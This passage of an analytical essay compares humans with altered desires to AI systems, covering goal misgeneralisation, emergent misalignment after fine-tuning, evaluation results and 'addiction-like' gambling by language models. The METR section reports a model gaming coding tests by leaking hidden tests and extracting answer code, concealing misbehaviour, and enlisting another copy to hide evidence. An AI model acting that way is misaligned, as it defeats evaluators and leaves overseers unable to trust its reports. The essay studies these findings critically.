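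People whose desires have been different since infancy would be better evidence. Neurologists have described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their basic mental abilities were normal, but they behaved badly and seemed not to learn from punishment. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral and social questions. This may be because people have to care about certain things to learn about them, or because the same injury damaged both the caring and the learning. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

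The human evidence therefore supports a limited separation between desire and intelligence. A person's desires can change a great deal without a matching change in their scores for memory, reasoning or understanding, and an abnormal desire can direct skilful, flexible behaviour. This makes it hard to maintain that a worthless goal must damage the mind that has it. But the tests were often narrow, as EVR's were, and all of these people still wanted things other than appliances, bets or thinness. We have no example of a person who developed great ability while caring about only one worthless thing, so anyone who thinks such a mind could exist has to rely on arguments about other kinds of agent.

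## Artificial systems that are skilled and misdirected

Trained machines can provide some of the evidence missing from the human cases. The patients all developed their abilities while they had ordinary goals, but a machine that learns by trial and error can acquire all its skills in pursuit of a single reward. Experimenters can also copy the machine, record its entire training, and then move the object they intended it to seek.

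### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration using CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

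They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skill carried over to the new levels, but the goal its designers intended did not. If it had blundered into the monsters, the failure would have been one of capability instead. Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little of the intended reward, but its behaviour is still better explained as the pursuit of some other reward than as the output of a device following a fixed rule.

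An agent that isn't pursuing the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and the trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. Even that small advantage may have come from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

As with the pebble-sorting robot, more than one goal could explain the behaviour. The agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which favoured moving right, but they don't claim to have ruled out every alternative.

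The agent's goal depended on where the coin appeared during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level would fetch them from anywhere in a level.

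In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the experimenters instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Like the woman who came to care about the sales table for its own sake, the agent seemed to value keys even when they no longer helped it open chests.

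Unlike the human patients, these agents developed their skills under a single, trivial reward. But the skills were modest, and a program that plays an arcade game cannot evaluate whether its goal is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon could therefore accept all the findings about the coin and still expect a generally intelligent machine to behave differently.

### A model that kept returning to a bridge

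In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3 Sonnet something like a fixation. They had found a feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge, whatever people asked about. When someone asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

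That answer is fluent and makes sense as a way to spend $10, so the model clearly still understood language and money. But Anthropic presented the change through sample conversations, not test scores, so the demonstration doesn't show how much ability the model lost. The model was certainly less useful for conversations about other subjects. One theme had taken over its conversation, much as Denys describes in obsessional patients, but it had no evident plan to do anything about the bridge.

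Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a machine's abilities, which are what it can do when the situation calls for it, from its dispositions, which are what it does when its abilities are intact. Experimenters can find out which has changed by comparing the machine with an unaltered copy and testing both on unrelated tasks. Doctors can't do this with people because they have no copy of the patient from before the illness. Schulz and Scheuber cite work from 2026 in which an intervention on a model's internal activity changed its choices, and therefore its disposition, but left its skills in place.

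### Bad behaviour after narrow training

Companies often fine-tune a finished language model, giving it extra training to adapt it to a particular job. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, and some claimed that AI should enslave humans. A press summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), reports that the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave bad answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave no bad answers to those questions.

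This effect is called "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

The extra training may have made the models say terrible things simply by damaging them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) investigated this by fine-tuning eight models on each of 13 sets of examples, producing 104 altered models. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, abuse and discrimination, on subjects outside the training. They also tested each model's general knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions.

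Their measure of misbehaviour takes account of how much room a model had to get worse. If 20% of a model's answers were bad before the training and 40% were bad afterwards, the rise is 0.25, because the model has gone a quarter of the way from 20% to 100%. These are the averages for each model, with the last two columns in percentage points:

| Model | Rise in misbehaviour | Change in ability | Change in share of coherent answers |
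|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B became much worse behaved but lost less than two points of ability. Gemma-3-12B became worse behaved and did slightly better on the ability tests. Ministral-3-14B is less clear, because it had both the largest rise in misbehaviour and the largest loss of ability. The last model in the table is not evidence either way on whether ability survives a bad disposition, because its disposition hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method had little effect on it because of its unusual design.

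When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts but with good answers, the models' behaviour hardly got worse, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the misbehaviour.

The drop in coherence is harder to dismiss. More than a quarter of Qwen3-8B's answers went from coherent to muddled, although its ability scores rose a little. A model that can still do sums but often fails to reply sensibly has lost an ability that a multiple-choice test might miss, as EVR's intelligence tests missed what was wrong with him. The language models that graded the answers also left out the muddled ones when they counted misbehaviour. Some of what they did count, such as false statements, could come from ignorance as easily as from a bad disposition.

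*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models tend to learn the narrow task before they start to misbehave more widely. In one example, a model trained on insecure code for 40 steps misbehaved on unrelated questions, but one trained for only 8 steps could do the task and didn't misbehave. Stopping early avoided the wider misbehaviour in 71% of cases, and the models kept an average of 93% of their performance on the task. So a model can have the skill without the wider misbehaviour, even though the same training can produce both.

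These results are fairly good evidence that a model's dispositions can get much worse while its tested abilities stay roughly the same. They don't show that the altered models had bad final goals, as the paperclip maximiser does, because a model that gives cruel advice about marriage, money and the future of humanity may not be trying to achieve anything.

### A score that depends on whose goal counts

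In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated a more capable system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model can complete half the time. It is not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

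METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it gets a better result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

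The estimate of the model's ability then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the remaining runs couldn't give a precise estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

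We can see why the treatment matters so much from an invented example. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three:

- If cheating is failure, the model succeeds on 4 out of 10, or 40%, so its horizon is shorter than 20 hours.
- If we leave out the cheating, it succeeds on 4 out of 7, or about 57%, so its horizon is longer than 20 hours.
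- If cheating is success, it succeeds on 7 out of 10, or 70%, so its horizon is longer still.

The model did the same things in all three cases, and only the goal we score it on changes. The cheating runs are failures for a customer who wants working software, because a program that only passes the tests is useless to them. If the model's own goal was to pass the tests, those runs were successes. Scores on Legg and Hutter's measure also depend on the choice of goal, since the tester decides what earns reward.

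None of the figures measures how well the model can program when it doesn't cheat. If a university catches a student with a stolen chemistry exam and gives her a zero, the zero doesn't mean that she knows no chemistry. She may have stolen the exam because she couldn't answer the questions, or because stealing it was quicker. Full marks would be misleading too, because they would reflect the theft rather than her knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, extracting hidden source code takes skill, but not the same skill as doing nearly seven weeks of honest programming.

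The choice of how to count cheating also affects how the model compares with others. When cheating counts as failure, Transformer puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and some benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its best rivals.

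It matters whether GPT-5.6 Sol misunderstood the rules or ignored them. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which suggests that some of the cheating might come from misunderstanding. But METR also reports that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour, and incidents that OpenAI described to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Hiding evidence makes little sense unless the model in some way registers that people would object. So at least some of the time, the model seems more indifferent to the rules than ignorant of them, though METR was mainly testing its abilities and says less about its motives.

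METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misconduct. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A model that cheats to pass the tests on a coding task is probably the best example of a highly skilled machine pursuing something its makers didn't want. It isn't an example of an obsessive goal, because passing tests hasn't crowded out everything else if the same model then helps somebody plan a holiday.

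### Consistent errors and scattered errors

The agent that runs past the coin makes the same mistake every time. Other systems fail differently on each attempt, and those failures are hard to explain as the pursuit of any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

They used a standard way of dividing up error:

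error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and we ask each of three models twice:

- One answers 14 both times. Its bias is 4, so its error is 16, all of it from bias.
- One answers 6 and then 14. Its average is exactly right, so its error is also 16, all of it from variance.
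- One answers 12 and then 16. Its average is 14, so it has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, for an error of 20.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the model that always answers 14, 1 for the model whose answers range from 6 to 14, and 0.2 for the other model. They applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question.

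The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts were more incoherent, although they were right about as often. The pattern is therefore probably not just a result of harder questions taking longer.

Model size had a less regular effect. Within one family of models, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the correct goal sooner than they learned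 to pursue it reliably.

If that pattern holds for much more capable machines, their failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the behaviour of a paperclip maximiser, which is roughly what Hägele and colleagues conclude. A maximiser must carry out very long plans, and small random errors tend to add up over a long plan unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts is one correction, and averaging ten cuts the variance to about a tenth. But this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as melting down a bridge.

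The results call for caution because the frontier models in the study date from 2025 and are much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had aimed at more or less the right thing. They say that if designers specify a goal badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink, which is the accident Bostrom had in mind.

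Inconsistent answers also don't prove that an agent has no stable goal. A model with the goal of failing a test undetected, for example, might deliberately vary its wrong answers. There's no sign that the models in this study did so, but the measure couldn't distinguish deliberate variation from confusion.

### Calling a machine addicted

People increasingly use psychiatric words for machines that behave strangely. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of whether the words fit. The researchers gave six language models $100 each to play an imaginary slot machine. Every spin had a 30% chance of paying out three times the bet, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average, and the best way to keep the money was not to play.

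When every bet had to be $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from about 5% for the most careful model to 72% for Llama-3.1-8B. After a loss, they also tended to bet a larger share of their remaining money. In another game, prompts that encouraged the models to set their own targets roughly doubled bankruptcies, and the models raised their targets during play in almost half the games.

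Bigger bets would ruin anyone faster, so Lee and colleagues tried to separate the size of the bets from the freedom to choose them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of rules:

1. With a fixed stake of $70, it went bankrupt in 2% of games.
2. When it could choose a stake of up to $70 once and then had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%.
3. When it could choose again after every round, it went bankrupt in 85%.
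4. When it could also bet its whole balance, it went bankrupt in 80%.

This looks much like a gambler chasing his losses. But some of the difference may come from the game itself. A player who loses $70 out of $100 has only $30 left and can't make another $70 bet, so the rules may have limited the model's losses as much as its own caution did.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, and say they aren't claiming the models crave anything. A model might behave this way because it has a strong disposition to bet, or because it is bad at working out that betting loses money. When Lee and colleagues told the models to maximise their expected winnings, the gap between free and fixed betting narrowed in every model that had one. That suggests the models could have played better than they did, so at least part of the problem was disposition. Human addicts would rarely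 improve so much after being reminded of the odds.

Another possibility is that the models were continuing a familiar story. Their training text includes many stories about gamblers who double their bets and lose everything. Schulz and Scheuber point out that half of the prompts also said the slot machine might have hidden patterns. The models' reasoning showed the most signs of an illusion of control with those prompts, which had more or less described the illusion. Lee and colleagues showed the models a sample game in which the player kept raising his bets, and it increased bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons. That makes simple copying of an example unlikely, but one more example may have had little effect because the models had already learned from many similar stories in training.

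### What the word would have to mean

Schulz and Scheuber set three conditions for saying that a machine's state corresponds to a psychiatric process in people. Something in the machine's history must have caused the change, nothing other than a process that it shares with people must explain the change, and the results must fit one theory of that process better than its rivals. They judged the 43 studies in their review by these conditions:

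- Eleven studies fully met the condition about causes, and 25 partly met it. Most had compared the machine with an identical copy, but many had recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output.
- In 13 studies, the data supported some explanation other than a process shared with people. In 12 of these, a description, an instruction or a change in the wording was enough to produce at least part of the effect.
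- Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none of them got a conclusive result.

No human coder has checked the language models' ratings, and one of the 43 studies was Schulz's own.

Schulz and Scheuber point out a problem with an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored as calm at first, as highly anxious after reading a story about a traumatic event, and lower again after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other companies to predict how a person who had read the same texts would score. All three predicted the rise and the fall, and roughly how large each would be. GPT-4 might have been in a state like anxiety, or it might have written what usually follows such a story. We can't tell which from the experiment, because either would produce the same scores.

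These changes also differ in how long they last. GPT-4's "anxiety" would vanish in a new conversation, because the story was only part of the text it had been given. The same goes for the slot-machine players, whose losses existed only in the record of the game, whereas a human gambler still has his debts and cravings after he stops playing. But training altered Betley and colleagues' models themselves, so the bad behaviour carried over into new conversations.

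Looking inside a model can help if researchers test whether the patterns they find cause the behaviour, since a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. Lee and colleagues used the internal activity of two of the models to partly predict how aggressively those models would bet. But strengthening the pattern they had used for the prediction didn't change the bets. They could increase the bets only after they built another pattern from the difference between the models' bold and cautious bets.

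Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, that matching behaviour isn't enough. They start from a theory that mental disorders are symptoms that keep one another going, as when guilt causes low mood, which causes hopelessness, which causes more guilt. They amplified patterns for single symptoms in 12 language models while the models repeatedly answered the same 30 questions. Related symptoms also became stronger, and many persisted after the researchers stopped amplifying the first one. This is closer to what "trapped" means in a patient than a single gloomy reply would be. But each model could read its previous answers as it wrote new ones, so its answers might have stayed gloomy only for consistency with the earlier ones. The researchers think this explanation either fits their results less well than their own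 or is compatible with it.

The test for obsession differs from the test for addiction, because an obsessive goal has to crowd out nearly everything else. To find out whether a system playing a slot machine had such a goal, we could offer it something it otherwise reliably chose and see whether it gave that up to keep betting. We could also make the winnings worthless, as Gillan and colleagues did with their patients, and see whether it stopped. If it stopped, it had probably been betting for the money. If it kept betting, we would still have to find out whether it wanted to bet for the sake of betting or was only acting out of habit.
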